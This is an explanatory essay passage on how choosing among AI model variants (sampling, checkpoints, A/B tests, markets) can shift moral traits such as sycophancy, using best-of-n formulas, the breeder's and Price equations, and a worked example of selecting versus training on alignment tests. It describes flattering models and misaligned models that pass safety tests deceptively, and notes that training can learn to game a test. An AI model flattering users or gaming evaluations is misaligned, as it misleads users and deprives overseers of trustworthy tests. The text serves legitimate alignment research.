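# Choosing among AI model variants: sampling, checkpoints, A/B tests and markets as pressures on a model's moral dispositions

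## The stages at which developers choose among variants

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text. Given a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and a chatbot writes its answer by drawing tokens one at a time from those probabilities. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, billions of numbers that start out random and that developers set by training. Most training adjusts one set of weights, a little at a time. At some stages, though, developers have several finished candidates, such as different answers to one question or copies of the model from different days of training, and they keep only one or a few. Users and firms do something similar later, when they pick one model over another. Each candidate is a variant, and selection means keeping some variants and discarding others according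 to a score, without altering them.

Philosophers care whether selection adds anything to a model's moral dispositions, such as its honesty or its tendency to flatter, because debunking arguments about human morality appeal to selection. In these arguments, evolution favoured whatever moral beliefs helped our ancestors reproduce, whether or not the beliefs were correct. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether an AI's values have a similar history.

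### From random weights to a chatbot

The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, has documented in unusual detail how it made a family of models. With *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), it released the models' data, code and intermediate copies. The larger size, with 32 billion weights, is a good worked example.

The developers first pretrained the model on about 5.5 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers and computer code. At each step, the training program compared the model's predictions with the tokens that actually came next, calculated which direction to move each weight to make those tokens more probable, and moved all the weights slightly that way. This adjustment is called a gradient update, and the learning rate sets its size. Two shorter stages of the same kind followed, one weighted towards maths, code and question-answering, the other towards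 long documents. The three stages took about 47 days on up to 1,024 graphics processors and produced a base model, which continues text competently but makes a poor assistant.

Post-training took about nine more days. In supervised fine-tuning, the developers trained the base model on about 2.25 million example answers. In preference tuning, they used pairs of answers, one better and one worse, and updated the weights to make the better one more probable relative to the worse. They finished with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a checking program or a second model scores them, and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely. Many developers take these scores from a reward model, which is trained on human or AI preferences to rate new answers numerically. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a post-mortem of a ChatGPT update that the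 company withdrew for flattering its users, describes the same sequence of base model, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

### Modifying and selecting

Write θ for a model's weights, L for its error on a batch of training text and η for the learning rate. A gradient update replaces θ with

θ′ = θ − η∇L(θ),

where ∇L(θ) lists how steeply the error changes with each weight. Selection starts from models θ₁, …, θₖ that already exist and a score S, and returns whichever θᵢ has the highest S(θᵢ).

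An update produces a new model, whereas selection discards some existing models and keeps another with its weights unchanged. Selection therefore cannot give a model a trait that none of the candidates had. If ten candidates all flatter users equally often, choosing one of them leaves the rate of flattery the same, whatever score is used to choose. An update can raise that rate above the level of any earlier version.

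Reinforcement learning looks like a hybrid. For each prompt, the training program for Olmo 3 drew a group of answers and gave each one an "advantage", its reward minus the group's average:

Aᵢ = rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G).

Answers above the average became more probable and answers below it less so. When every answer in a group earned the same reward, all the advantages were zero, so the program discarded the group. Although the answers compete, reinforcement learning counts as modifying the model because the update changes its weights, and low-scoring answers contribute to that change by pushing the model away from them.

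Developers can use the same measure both to train a model and to choose among finished models. In the update that OpenAI withdrew, thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users fed a reward signal in training, which changed the model's weights. OpenAI also compares such ratings in user tests before a release, where they can only influence whether a finished model is chosen. If a model trained and tested this way becomes more flattering, we can't tell whether training or selection was responsible just from knowing that users liked flattery.

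### Choosing among answers

Best-of-n sampling happens while someone is using the model. Software draws n answers to the same prompt, a reward model rates each one, and the user sees only the highest-rated. Lambert notes in the post-training textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the "Pro" tiers of chat services often use related techniques, which spend extra computation to get a better answer. Best-of-n doesn't change the model's weights, so *RewardBench 2* (2025), a test suite for reward models, treats it as a way of using a model, distinct from training.

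Rejection sampling begins the same way and then trains the model on the best answers. Part of its appeal, according to *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025), is that people find it much easier to pick the best of several answers than to write a good one. In Lambert's description, developers choose a set of prompts, have the current model write several answers to each, rank the answers with a reward model, and fine-tune the starting checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) on the top ones.

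Developers can choose the "top" answers in two ways, which Lambert illustrates with five prompts that have four answers each. If the developers keep the best answer to each prompt, the kept answers score 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. If they keep the five best answers overall, the scores are 0.9, 0.8, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.7, with two answers to the third prompt and none to the fifth. The second method therefore selects among subjects as well as among answers. If a reward model gave low scores to any answer containing bad news, this method would leave fewer of the prompts that require a model to deliver bad news.

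Developers report drawing small numbers of candidates. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), which describes a model for agents that act in the physical world, reports four reasoning attempts per question. Ettinger and colleagues drew up to sixteen answers per prompt for one set of coding problems and kept those that passed automatic tests. *Reasoning Reranking with Semantic IDs as the Sole Item Representation* (2026), which describes training models to reorder lists of items, reports drawing eight and using a checking program to keep the first that passed. For the smaller model, 6,000 prompts produced 1,940 usable answers, so about two thirds of the prompts produced none. Fine-tuning on the usable answers did not improve that model's performance on the development set.

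In all three cases the central test was pass-or-fail on correctness. Such a test gives a frank correct answer and an ingratiating one the same result, so it selects for a moral trait only if that trait correlates with passing. A reward model trained on people's preferences can favor one of these answers over the other, because it rates manner as well as content.

### Choosing among checkpoints, seeds and runs

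Training programs regularly save checkpoints, partly to guard against crashes, and each checkpoint is a usable model. Developers also produce variants by repeating runs with different settings or a different seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the order of the data. At this stage, engineers choose among the variants, usually by average score on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions.

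For supervised fine-tuning, Ettinger and colleagues tried four learning rates in parallel for 36 hours, using 256 processors for each, and spent about 12 more hours on evaluation and merging. They used benchmarks to pick the best candidates, then asked each one a series of informal "vibe-test" questions and took their impressions into account in the final choice. This is one point where a developer's moral reaction to a model could affect which variant is chosen.

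The checkpoint they chose was a weighted average of two candidates trained with different learning rates. Such merging is partly selection and partly modification, because it creates new weights without a gradient update, and a variant that would have been rejected on its own can still contribute to them. It is also common. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes averaging recent checkpoints over three different windows at each point in pretraining and keeping the best of the three averages. The base model chosen for post-training was itself one of these averages.

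The number of candidates depends on whether one counts every saved checkpoint or only the versions considered for release. The linguistic experiments in *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) used 27 checkpoints from Pythia, a family of models released for research, and all seven public checkpoints of the instruction-tuned OLMo 2 7B. Most saved checkpoints are never considered for release. Developers more often choose among a handful of runs, and the choice can depend on how the runs are scored. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) reports a comparison of five fine-tuning learning rates at each size of Qwen3, another family of open models. No moderate rate was best throughout, and the ranking of the five changed with both model size and the way the researchers averaged the benchmarks.

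Developers can keep the variants they don't choose, because these are files that cost little to store. Ettinger and colleagues, for example, published their intermediate checkpoints. Developers often train the chosen variant further. After the first release, Ettinger's team continued its best reinforcement-learning run for another 21 days and released the result as Olmo 3.1 Think.

### A/B tests and release decisions

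An A/B test gives randomly chosen users different versions of a product and compares their behaviour. The variants are finished models, and there may be only two, a new candidate and the model already in service. At OpenAI, staff test many small changes separately, then combine them into one updated model and review it. They test it on sets of questions covering maths, coding, personality and general usefulness, and experts talk with it and judge it. After safety evaluations, the company gives the model to a small share of ChatGPT's users and tracks thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use.

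People at OpenAI make the decision after weighing all these figures. In April 2025 they released an update that users in the A/B test seemed to like, although some expert testers had found its behaviour slightly off. OpenAI restored the previous version within days. A model that loses at this stage can return to service as long as the company keeps its weights.

### Choice by users and firms

Once several models are available, people who had no part in making them choose among them. Each person's choice depends on a different mix of price, speed, quality and habit. Nobody computes a common score, although observers can infer one from revenue or numbers of users. There are many models to choose from. To find out which benchmarks rank models alike, Ettinger and colleagues gathered results from 70 open-weight models by other developers, meaning models whose weights anyone may download. A developer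 may retire a model that loses users, but copies of an open-weight model stay in circulation.

A successful model can also pass its traits to models at rival firms. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, tells a story, which he labels fictional and speculative, in which corporations with less capable designs copy more capable ones. The phrase "more useful-seeming models", from the textbook section *Evolutionary Pressures*, is a useful refinement, since a firm copies what appears to work. Some copying already happens through training data. The example answers used to train Olmo 3 came partly from two Chinese models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. Ettinger and colleagues filtered out answers that mentioned other developers or whose reasoning reflected Chinese political values, evidently because they expected Olmo 3 to pick up traits from the text. Whether such copying makes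 market competition a form of natural selection is contested.

### Lewontin's three conditions

Evolutionary biology has a test for when selection among variants changes a population over generations. In *The Units of Selection*, Lewontin (1970) reduced Darwin's theory to three principles: individuals differ; different kinds of individual survive and reproduce at different rates; and parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations. In *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, Godfrey-Smith (2007) points out that the third principle is stronger than necessary. If tall individuals have more offspring and height is heritable, the next generation will be taller even if height no longer affects survival or reproduction. Only the trait has to be heritable, and Lewontin's later wording requires only that. The three conditions are then variation,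 inheritance and differential propagation.

The conditions for evolution by selection apply well beyond biology. Lewontin specified no mechanism of inheritance and allowed for cultural transmission. Godfrey-Smith requires only that offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble randomly chosen members of the earlier generation, and he treats the difference between natural and artificial selection as theoretically unimportant. The conditions can therefore apply when a person or a piece of software does the choosing.

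Language models can inherit traits through weights, outputs or training recipes. Olmo 3.1 Think inherited its traits through weights, because its training continued from the winning run. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* used outputs alone, starting again from the pretraining checkpoint and training on selected answers from a model that had been through reinforcement learning. A recipe can also pass between models that share no weights. The Olmo team worked out its methods on models with 7 billion weights or fewer, then applied them to the 32-billion-weight model.

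| Stage | Variation | Inheritance | Differential propagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n at the time of use | Yes, among answers | No | No: the winner reaches the user and leaves no descendants |
| Rejection sampling | Yes, among answers | Yes, through outputs used as training data | Yes: only the winners enter training |
| Choice of checkpoint, seed or run | Yes | Yes, if later training starts from the winner or reuses its recipe | Yes, on the same condition |
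| A/B test and release decision | Yes, though perhaps between only two models | In part, mostly through recipe and outputs | In part: the winner gets the users, and later models may draw on it |
| Choice by users and firms | Yes | In part, where developers build on a model or imitate it | In part: popularity brings use, and copying only sometimes follows |

The first row matches what Godfrey-Smith calls culling. In his example, a disease kills more individuals of type B than of type A, which changes the mix of types even though no one reproduces. He regards culling as a part of evolution by natural selection that isn't enough on its own. Best-of-n sampling culls a new set of responses at every prompt. A developer also culls when it picks the last checkpoint of a line and then abandons that line.

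In rejection sampling the variants are answers, and their descendants are the retrained model's later answers, which resemble the ones the developers kept. Each round produces one generation, so a trait can build up over many generations only if developers repeat the cycle and each new model still produces varied answers. The release row is marked "in part" because an approved update can pass on its reward signals and answers without passing on its weights. OpenAI describes starting post-training from a pretrained base model and using fine-tuning data that include responses by existing models.

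### Measuring a moral disposition

A moral disposition is a stable tendency to act or judge in a morally relevant way. One dishonest answer does not establish it, because a model's answers to the same prompt vary from draw to draw. Researchers instead fix a set of prompts and a rule m(x, y) that scores answer y to prompt x. To measure one form of sycophancy, which is agreeing with or flattering a user where accuracy or sound judgment calls for something else, the rule could give 1 if the model abandons a correct claim when the user objects and 0 if it does not. The disposition of a model with weights θ is then an average,

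D(θ) = mean of m(x, y) over the prompts x and over answers y drawn from the model.

Asking a model whether flattery is wrong measures its judgment, which may not match its tendency to flatter. Best-of-n sampling leaves θ, and therefore D(θ), unchanged, but users see only the winning answers, which may be more or less flattering than the model's average answer. Researchers therefore have to specify whether they are measuring the model alone or the model together with its selector.

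Chance makes it hard to compare checkpoints. Suppose a checkpoint gives in on 20 of 200 independent prompts, or 10 per cent. The standard error is √(0.1 × 0.9 / 200), about 2.1 percentage points, so two such checkpoints would have to differ by about six points before chance became an unlikely explanation. Repeating the tests reduces this problem. Ettinger and colleagues averaged three runs for every score of their smaller reasoning model, and on some mathematics tests they drew 32 answers to each question.

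Researchers can track a disposition through training by giving the same test to successive checkpoints. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) does this for attitudes to risk, which are not moral in themselves, and tentatively traces the difference in these attitudes between the reasoning and conversational versions of Olmo 3 to the first stage of fine-tuning. The *Olmo 3* results include a safety score in a table that otherwise covers capabilities and chat quality. The smaller reasoning model's score rose from 65.8 after supervised fine-tuning to 67.7 after preference tuning and 70.7 after reinforcement learning.

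A rise like that cannot be attributed to selection, because gradient updates change the model between stages. The contribution of a choice is the winner's score on the disposition minus the average score of all the candidates at the same stage, or D(winner) − mean D(candidates). Calculating it requires scoring the losers too. When OpenAI launched the April 2025 update, its release process included no sycophancy evaluation for any candidate.

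## How much choosing the best candidate can change a moral trait

When nobody has scored the losing candidates for flattery, we can still use probability theory to estimate how much choosing the winner changed that trait. The estimate depends on the number of candidates, how much they differ in flattery, and how strongly flattery correlates with the selection score. For best-of-n sampling, there is an exact formula.

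### An exact formula for best-of-n sampling

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove the formula for any behaviour that an observer can score. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) Let g(y) be 1 if answer y flatters the user and 0 if it doesn't. Let U(y), the reward quantile of y, be the probability that another answer from the same model to the same prompt earns no higher a reward. An answer with U = 0.9 scores at least as well as 90 per cent of the model's answers. Then

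flattery rate with selection − flattery rate without it = n × Cov(g, Uⁿ⁻¹).

The covariance, Cov, is the average of the product of two quantities minus the product of their averages. It is calculated over single, unselected answers and is positive when flattering answers tend to rank higher by reward.

The proof is short. Each of the n answers is equally likely to win, so the probability that the winner flatters is n times the probability that the first answer flatters and also beats all the others. An answer with quantile U beats any one rival with probability U. The rivals are independent draws, so it beats all n − 1 of them with probability Uⁿ⁻¹. If E stands for an average over unselected answers, this gives

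flattery rate with selection = n × E[g × Uⁿ⁻¹].

Some answer always wins, so the line above must equal 1 when g = 1 for every answer, which means n × E[Uⁿ⁻¹] = 1. The unselected rate, E[g], therefore equals n × E[g] × E[Uⁿ⁻¹]. Subtracting this from the line above leaves n times the covariance of g and Uⁿ⁻¹. The proof assumes that two answers never tie for the highest reward, so it doesn't cover pass-or-fail tests.

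Suppose, for example, that an answer at reward quantile u has a probability of 0.1 + 0.2u of being flattering, so the rate rises from 10 per cent for the lowest-rated answers to 30 per cent for the highest-rated. Without selection, quantiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and average 0.5, which gives a flattery rate of 20 per cent. The highest-rated of n draws lies below quantile u only if all n draws do, which has probability uⁿ, so its quantile averages n/(n + 1). The flattery rate among winners is therefore 0.1 + 0.2n/(n + 1). This is 26 per cent for n = 4 and 28.8 per cent for n = 16, and it never exceeds the 30 per cent rate of the very highest-rated answers. The covariance formula gives the same six-point rise for n = 4: 4 × 0.2 × (1/5 − 1/2 × 1/4) = 0.06.

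More selection doesn't always push a trait further in the same direction. If a reward model rated pleasant answers above clumsy ones and very good corrections above both, flattery would be most common in the upper middle of the ranking and absent at the top. The curve 3u²(1 − u) has that shape, peaking at 44 per cent two-thirds of the way up the ranking (u = 2/3).

| Number of answers drawn | Flattery rate if the chance is 0.1 + 0.2u | Flattery rate if the chance is 3u²(1 − u) |
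|---|---|---|
| 1 (no selection) | 20% | 25% |
| 2 | 23.3% | 30% |
| 4 | 26% | 28.6% |
| 16 | 28.8% | 14.0% |
| 100 | 29.8% | 2.9% |

In the right-hand column, someone who tested only best-of-2 would conclude that the reward model encourages flattery, while testing best-of-16 would lead to the opposite conclusion. The reverse can also happen if a reward model usually rates frank answers higher but gives its very highest ratings to a few ingratiating ones, which would be selected often only when n is large.

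Best-of-n has a limited effect on rare behaviour. The selected answer can show a behaviour only if at least one of the n answers does, so a behaviour with an unselected rate of p can't rise above 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A model that lies in one answer out of 1,000 will lie in at most 1.6 per cent of best-of-16 answers, and only if the reward model ranks every lie above every honest answer. For a model that flatters in 20 per cent of answers, the equivalent maximum is 97 per cent. The effect of selection also depends on how much the model's behaviour varies. When g is 0 or 1, its covariance with any other quantity contains the factor p(1 − p), which is zero for a model that always behaves the same way.

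Shapira and colleagues also derive a corresponding formula for reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The change in flattery is the covariance of g with e^(βr), divided by the average of e^(βr), where r is the reward and β measures how strongly training pushes towards high rewards. This training also reweights the starting model's answers towards those with high rewards, but it responds to the size of the gaps between rewards, whereas best-of-n uses only the ranking of the answers. The training formula describes an ideal end point that real training only approximates, while the best-of-n formula describes the actual procedure. A developer who trains a model and then applies best-of-n has to calculate the best-of-n covariance over the trained model's answers, because training has changed which answers are common.

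Much then depends on why a reward model would favour flattery. The relevant pairs of answers shown to raters are those in which one answer agrees with a user's mistake and the other corrects it. Shapira and colleagues show that, under the standard statistical model of such choices and with unlimited data, agreeing answers earn a higher average reward exactly when the average log-odds of raters preferring them is positive. (The log-odds of a probability P is ln(P/(1 − P)).) A majority vote can give a different result. For example, if raters prefer the agreeing answer 55 per cent of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but in the tenth the correction is so good that they prefer it 95 per cent of the time, the average log-odds is 0.9 × 0.20 − 0.1 × 2.94, or about −0.11. The reward then favours correction on average, even though raters lean towards agreement in most pairs.

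### Choosing among whole models

When a developer chooses among checkpoints or seeds, the trait is each model's overall flattery rate, D. The usual approximation treats D and the selection score as jointly normal across candidates: both follow bell curves, and the average D rises in a straight line with the score. Let σ be the standard deviation of D among the candidates and ρ the correlation between D and the score. A candidate whose score is z standard deviations above average then has an expected flattery rate ρσz above average. The winner's z is the highest of n normal draws. If eₙ is the expected value of that highest draw, then

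expected shift in the trait = ρ × σ × eₙ.

The last factor, eₙ, comes from standard tables. *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (Cook, 2026) gives the expected gap between the highest and lowest draws as 1.128 standard deviations for two draws, 3.078 for ten and 5.015 for a hundred. Because the normal distribution is symmetric, the highest draw is on average half that gap above the mean (Cook, 2022, *Order statistics for normal distributions*). So eₙ is about 0.56 for n = 2, 1.54 for n = 10 and 2.51 for n = 100.

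Suppose the rate of flattery across ten checkpoints has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points and a correlation of 0.3 with benchmark score (both figures are invented). The best of ten normally distributed scores is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so choosing the checkpoint with the highest score raises the expected rate of flattery by 0.3 × 2 × 1.54, or about 0.9 points. If the average checkpoint flatters on 10 per cent of test prompts, the chosen one will on average flatter on 10.9 per cent. With 100 checkpoints, the increase is about 1.5 points.

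Adding more candidates soon does little to increase the shift. DasGupta, Lahiri and Stoyanov (2014), in *Sharp Fixed n Bounds and Asymptotic Expansions*, calculate an expected maximum of 3.04 for 500 draws and 4.86 for a million, so even a million checkpoints would shift flattery by only 2.9 points in this example. They also warn against a popular shortcut, √(2 ln n), which gives 2.80 for 50 draws instead of the true 2.25 and so would overstate the effect of selection by about a quarter.

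A shift of 0.9 points is easy to miss. A 200-prompt test has a standard error of 2.1 points, and reducing that to 0.3 would take about 10,000 prompts. The shift is also an average over many such choices. With a correlation of 0.3, most of the variation in flattery is unrelated to the benchmark, so the winner will flatter less than the average candidate about three times in ten. A single release that flatters less than its rivals is therefore weak evidence about whether the benchmark favours flattery.

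The size of a correlated shift depends on how flattering the winner is on average, so it would also be wrong to look at whether the winner is the *most* flattering candidate. Gwern's *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* simulates how often one candidate comes top on two correlated traits. For an even chance of that, the correlation has to be about 0.78 among ten candidates and 0.91 among a hundred. Unless the correlation is perfect, the same candidate eventually becomes unlikely to come top on both traits as the number of candidates grows, but the winner's average on the second trait still keeps rising.

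Keeping more than one candidate weakens the effect. Gwern puts the second-highest of ten draws at 1.00 standard deviations above the mean, so the top two average 1.27. Ettinger and colleagues merged two fine-tuning candidates for Olmo 3. If a developer merged the top two candidates here, and the merged model's flattery fell midway between theirs, the expected shift would drop from 0.9 points to 0.8.

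### Repeated rounds and the breeder's equation

One choice among ten checkpoints moves flattery by less than a point. A larger change needs either a stronger correlation, a wider spread or several rounds. Animal breeders predict the effect of a round with the breeder's equation,

R = h² × S.

Here S, the selection differential, is how far the chosen parents exceed the average of their generation. The heritability, h², is the fraction of that advantage their offspring keep on average, and R is the resulting change between generations. If a farmer breeds from cows that give four litres a day more than the herd average, and h² is 0.25, the daughters will average one litre a day more than the herd.

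How much of a winning language model's extra flattery passes to later models depends on what developers reuse. If they continue training from the winner's weights, later models may keep most of it. If they reuse only the training recipe, with a new random seed, later models keep the flattery that the recipe caused but lose what came from the old seed.

If the whole 0.9-point shift carries over to the next round, and each round has ten new candidates with the same spread and correlation, ten rounds add 9.2 points and raise the rate from 10 per cent to about 19. If only half of each shift carries over, they add 4.6 points. Choosing once among 100 checkpoints uses the same number of candidates but adds only 1.5 points. Repeated selection therefore changes the trait far more than a single selection from a larger pool, provided that the shifts carry over and each round brings new differences to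 choose from.

Rejection sampling can be repeated, with each round's winning answers used to train the next model. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on the best of four answers, and the new model reproduces the distribution of winning answers exactly. Choosing the best of four answers from the new model is then equivalent to choosing the best of sixteen from the old one. In the example with a flattery chance of 0.1 + 0.2u, two rounds raise the rate to 28.8 per cent, and no number of further rounds can raise it above 30. A real model might exceed 30 per cent, because fine-tuning changes its weights and it may generalise, for instance by flattering users on subjects where it never did before. It may also lose variety and stop changing sooner.

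### The Price equation

The best-of-n formula and the breeder's equation both resemble a more general result from evolutionary biology, the Price equation, named after George Price. Let z be any measurable trait and w the relative fitness of each type, meaning its share of the next generation divided by its share of this one. In the notation of Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, the change in the average trait is

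Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz).

The covariance term is the change due to selection. The other term is the change in the types themselves, such as from mutation or imperfect transmission. In best-of-n sampling, an answer at quantile U has w = nUⁿ⁻¹. The answers don't change, so the second term is zero and the covariance term is exactly the formula of Shapira and colleagues. When a developer picks one of n models, w is n for the winner and 0 for the others, and the covariance is the winner's score minus the candidates' average.

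*Hybrid Evolutionary Computation for Continuous Optimization* (2013) applies the same division to evolutionary search algorithms. The selection step contributes only to the covariance term, because it adds no new solutions, and the steps that create new solutions contribute only to the second term. Developers could divide changes in a model's traits the same way. If the candidates flatter 10 per cent of the time on average, the winner 11 per cent, and the winner after more training 14 per cent, then selection added one percentage point and training added three.

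With several traits, Frank writes the selection term as Pα. P is a table of the variances and covariances of the traits, and α lists how steeply fitness rises with each trait when the others stay fixed. For flattery and accuracy,

change in flattery = Var(flattery) × α(flattery) + Cov(flattery, accuracy) × α(accuracy).

Suppose a benchmark gives no credit for flattery, so α(flattery) is zero. Selecting on that benchmark will still increase flattery if the more accurate candidates also happen to flatter more. This increase is the correlated shift. It depends on how accuracy and flattery covary among the candidates, so reading the benchmark's questions isn't enough to predict what selection on it will do.

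Frank also shows that when all the candidates lie close together, the slopes in α become gradients, and the same expression describes a single model moving by gradient descent. In selection, P is the variation among the existing candidates, while in ordinary gradient descent it is the developer's learning rate. So only training can change a trait that is the same in all the existing models.

Some biologists think the Price equation explains very little, and Martin Nowak and Matthijs van Veelen have called it a mathematical tautology. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, accepts the word, which he had used himself, but replies that rewriting a quantity in an equivalent form can reveal hidden relations. He also concedes that the equation in its abstract form can't follow a population through several rounds, because it doesn't specify the next generation's variation.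 This limits its use for language models, because the covariance between flattery and a benchmark among this year's checkpoints may not hold among next year's, which will come from different data and a different training recipe. The ten-round calculation above assumes that the covariance stays the same, and somebody would have to check that in every round.

### Bits and divergence as measures of selection strength

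One measure of how strongly a procedure selects is log₂ n, the number of yes-or-no questions needed to single out one of n candidates. Choosing among 16 candidates therefore provides at most four bits of information.

The other common measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the distribution of the selected answers with that of the unselected ones. It takes the logarithm of how much more probable selection made each answer, and averages this over the selected answers. Selection multiplies the probability of an answer at quantile U by nUⁿ⁻¹, and the logarithm of that multiplier averages

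ln n − (n − 1)/n.

The formula gives 0.64 for n = 4 and 1.84 for n = 16. For years researchers quoted it as the exact divergence, but Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely answers, one better than the other. As n grows, the better answer is chosen almost every time, and the divergence approaches ln 2, about 0.69. The formula keeps growing because it is calculated as if every further draw could bring a better answer.

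For long answers, the formula nearly equals the true divergence, because a model hardly ever writes the same long answer twice. Beirami and colleagues show that if no answer has a probability above δ, the formula exceeds the true divergence by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. With n = 16 and no answer more likely than one in a million, the error is below 0.0005. The gap matters when a model must give a one-word verdict, as in many tests of moral judgement.

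Neither measure predicts how selection will change a moral trait. With n fixed at 16, selection raises the flattery rate from 20 to 28.8 per cent if the chance of flattery is 0.1 + 0.2u, lowers it from 20 to 11.2 per cent if the chance is 0.3 − 0.2u, and leaves it at 20 per cent if the chance is a constant 0.2. The number of bits and the bound on the divergence are the same in all three cases. The two measures limit how far selection could move a trait, while the covariance determines the size and direction of the actual change. Researchers want a small divergence because it suggests that the model has kept its general abilities, but a trait that the reward model happens to favour can still change noticeably.

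### Choosing on noise

Selection scores contain measurement error, so a high score is partly luck. Suppose that ten checkpoints all have a true benchmark score of 70 and that the test has a standard error of one point. On average, the winner will score about 71.5 on the first test and about 70 on a retest. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. In this case, choosing the winner doesn't change any moral trait, because the checkpoints differ only in luck.

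Noise in the benchmark scores reduces the expected shift in flattery. If half the variance in the scores is noise unrelated to flattery, flattery's correlation with the measured score is √0.5 times its correlation with true benchmark ability. A correlation of 0.3 therefore becomes 0.21, and the expected shift from choosing the best of ten checkpoints falls from 0.9 points to about 0.65.

The winner's curse is more troublesome when developers select on the moral trait itself. Suppose ten checkpoints have true flattery rates that average 10 per cent with a standard deviation of 2 points, and the developer picks the one that flatters least on a 200-prompt test. The test's error variance is about 4.5 and the true variance is 4, so the measured rates have a standard deviation of √8.5, or about 2.9 points. On average, the winner's measured rate will be about 5.5 per cent and its true rate about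 7.9 per cent. The selection does reduce flattery, but a developer who published the winner's score from that test would be claiming more than twice the real improvement. Testing the winner on fresh prompts removes the bias.

Errors in a reward model are often worse than random noise because they may correlate with the trait. If the reward model overrates ingratiating answers, its errors contribute to the covariance between score and trait, and drawing more answers selects for ingratiation more strongly.

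### Keeping whatever passes a test

In many cases, the developer keeps a run if it passes a safety test and discards it if it fails. Alignment researchers have used a simple example to argue that this is fundamentally different from training a model to pass. In the example, a developer has many ideas for training a model, and 10 per cent of the resulting runs produce an aligned model, one with the goals the developer intended. The developer's test is right 90 per cent of the time for both aligned and misaligned models.

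Out of 1,000 runs, 100 are aligned and 90 of them pass. Of the 900 misaligned runs, 90 also pass. Half of the passing models are therefore aligned, so discarding models until one passes raises the developer's chance of an aligned model from 10 to 50 per cent. Bayes' rule gives the same result by multiplying the starting odds of 1 to 9 by the test's likelihood ratio, 0.9/0.1 = 9, to get odds of 1 to 1. In the covariance form, the covariance between passing and being aligned is 0.09 − 0.18 × 0.10 = 0.072, and dividing it by the pass rate of 0.18 gives the same increase of 40 percentage points.

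Suppose the developer now changes the training objective to penalise failing the test, and that for every misaligned model that fails, there is a misaligned model with similar weights that passes. Gradient descent can then avoid the penalty by moving to that model, without making the result more aligned. Nearly every run now passes, but the chance that a passing model is aligned may stay at 10 per cent.

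The 50 per cent figure is more certain than the 10 per cent, because it follows from the assumptions by arithmetic. The 10 per cent is a guess about where training would go, and it would be wrong if the penalty also pushed some runs towards alignment. Either way, selection doesn't change the candidates, so it can't teach any of them to pass the test, and the test stays as good at telling them apart as it was before.

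That holds only if the candidates' training didn't already include the test or something close to it. OpenAI's training did, because it used thumbs ratings both as a training reward and in user tests before release. Candidates that have learned to earn approval will tend to do well on a test of approval, whatever their other qualities. Developers also usually pick the highest scorer, rather than drawing runs at random until one clears a threshold, and they use earlier scores to decide what to try next. This turns selection into a search for high scores on the test. Experience with ordinary machine-learning benchmarks suggests that such a search makes a test less reliable, but more slowly than training on it does.

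If only 1 per cent of runs are aligned and aligned models are twice as likely to pass a test, a model that passes has a 2 per cent chance of being aligned. With the 90 per cent test, the chance would be about 8 per cent. Adding a second test helps if the two tests' errors are independent, but helps little if the same deceptive answer can fool both. Two 90 per cent tests with independent errors would raise the chance to 90 per cent at the original base rate of 10 per cent, and to 45 per cent at a base rate of 1 per cent.

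In the original example, 18 per cent of runs pass, so a developer needs between five and six runs on average to get one that passes. If it can afford only three, there is a 55 per cent chance that none will pass. If the developer then releases a failed model anyway, its overall chance of releasing an aligned model is about 23 per cent.

A small budget strengthens the case for training on the test, as does the possibility that such training improves alignment. If the training makes the test useless, reducing its likelihood ratio from 9 to 1, the developer loses a factor of nine in the odds. The developer then comes out ahead only if the training raises the share of aligned runs above 50 per cent. Defenders of the approach argue that a weak model early in training may have no way to cheat, so the easiest way to pass is to acquire the intended trait, which might then persist as the model grows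 more capable. Whether traits persist in this way is an empirical question.

A badly chosen test can do harm in either role. A test that rewards models for admitting few mistakes will fail a mostly honest model that admits its errors and pass a deceptive one that never does. Because an honest model is less likely to pass than a deceptive one (a likelihood ratio below 1), the developer would do better to choose a model at random.

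The calculation assumes that each run independently has a 10 per cent chance of being aligned. Real candidates are correlated, because they share data, code and designers, and often differ only in a seed or a learning rate. In the extreme case, the runs are either all aligned, with probability 10 per cent, or all misaligned. Even a misaligned run will eventually pass the test by luck, so a developer with unlimited retries always ends up with a passing model, and that model is aligned 10 per cent of the time. The test doesn't improve the odds, because the runs don't differ in alignment.

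However, each failure before the first pass divides by nine the odds that the passing run is aligned. If the first run passes, the chance that it is aligned is 50 per cent, as with independent runs. The chance falls to 10 per cent if one run fails before the pass, and to about 1 per cent if two do. After two failures, a developer has better odds with a new approach than with a third seed, as long as the new approach is different enough that it is unlikely to fail for the same reasons.

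## Experiments with best-of-n and rejection sampling

Best-of-n makes answers more or less flattering depending on whether the reward model tends to rank flattering answers above or below frank ones. Researchers have tested which effect occurs with real reward models, and how training a model on the winning answers changes its behavior.

### How often reward models favour agreement

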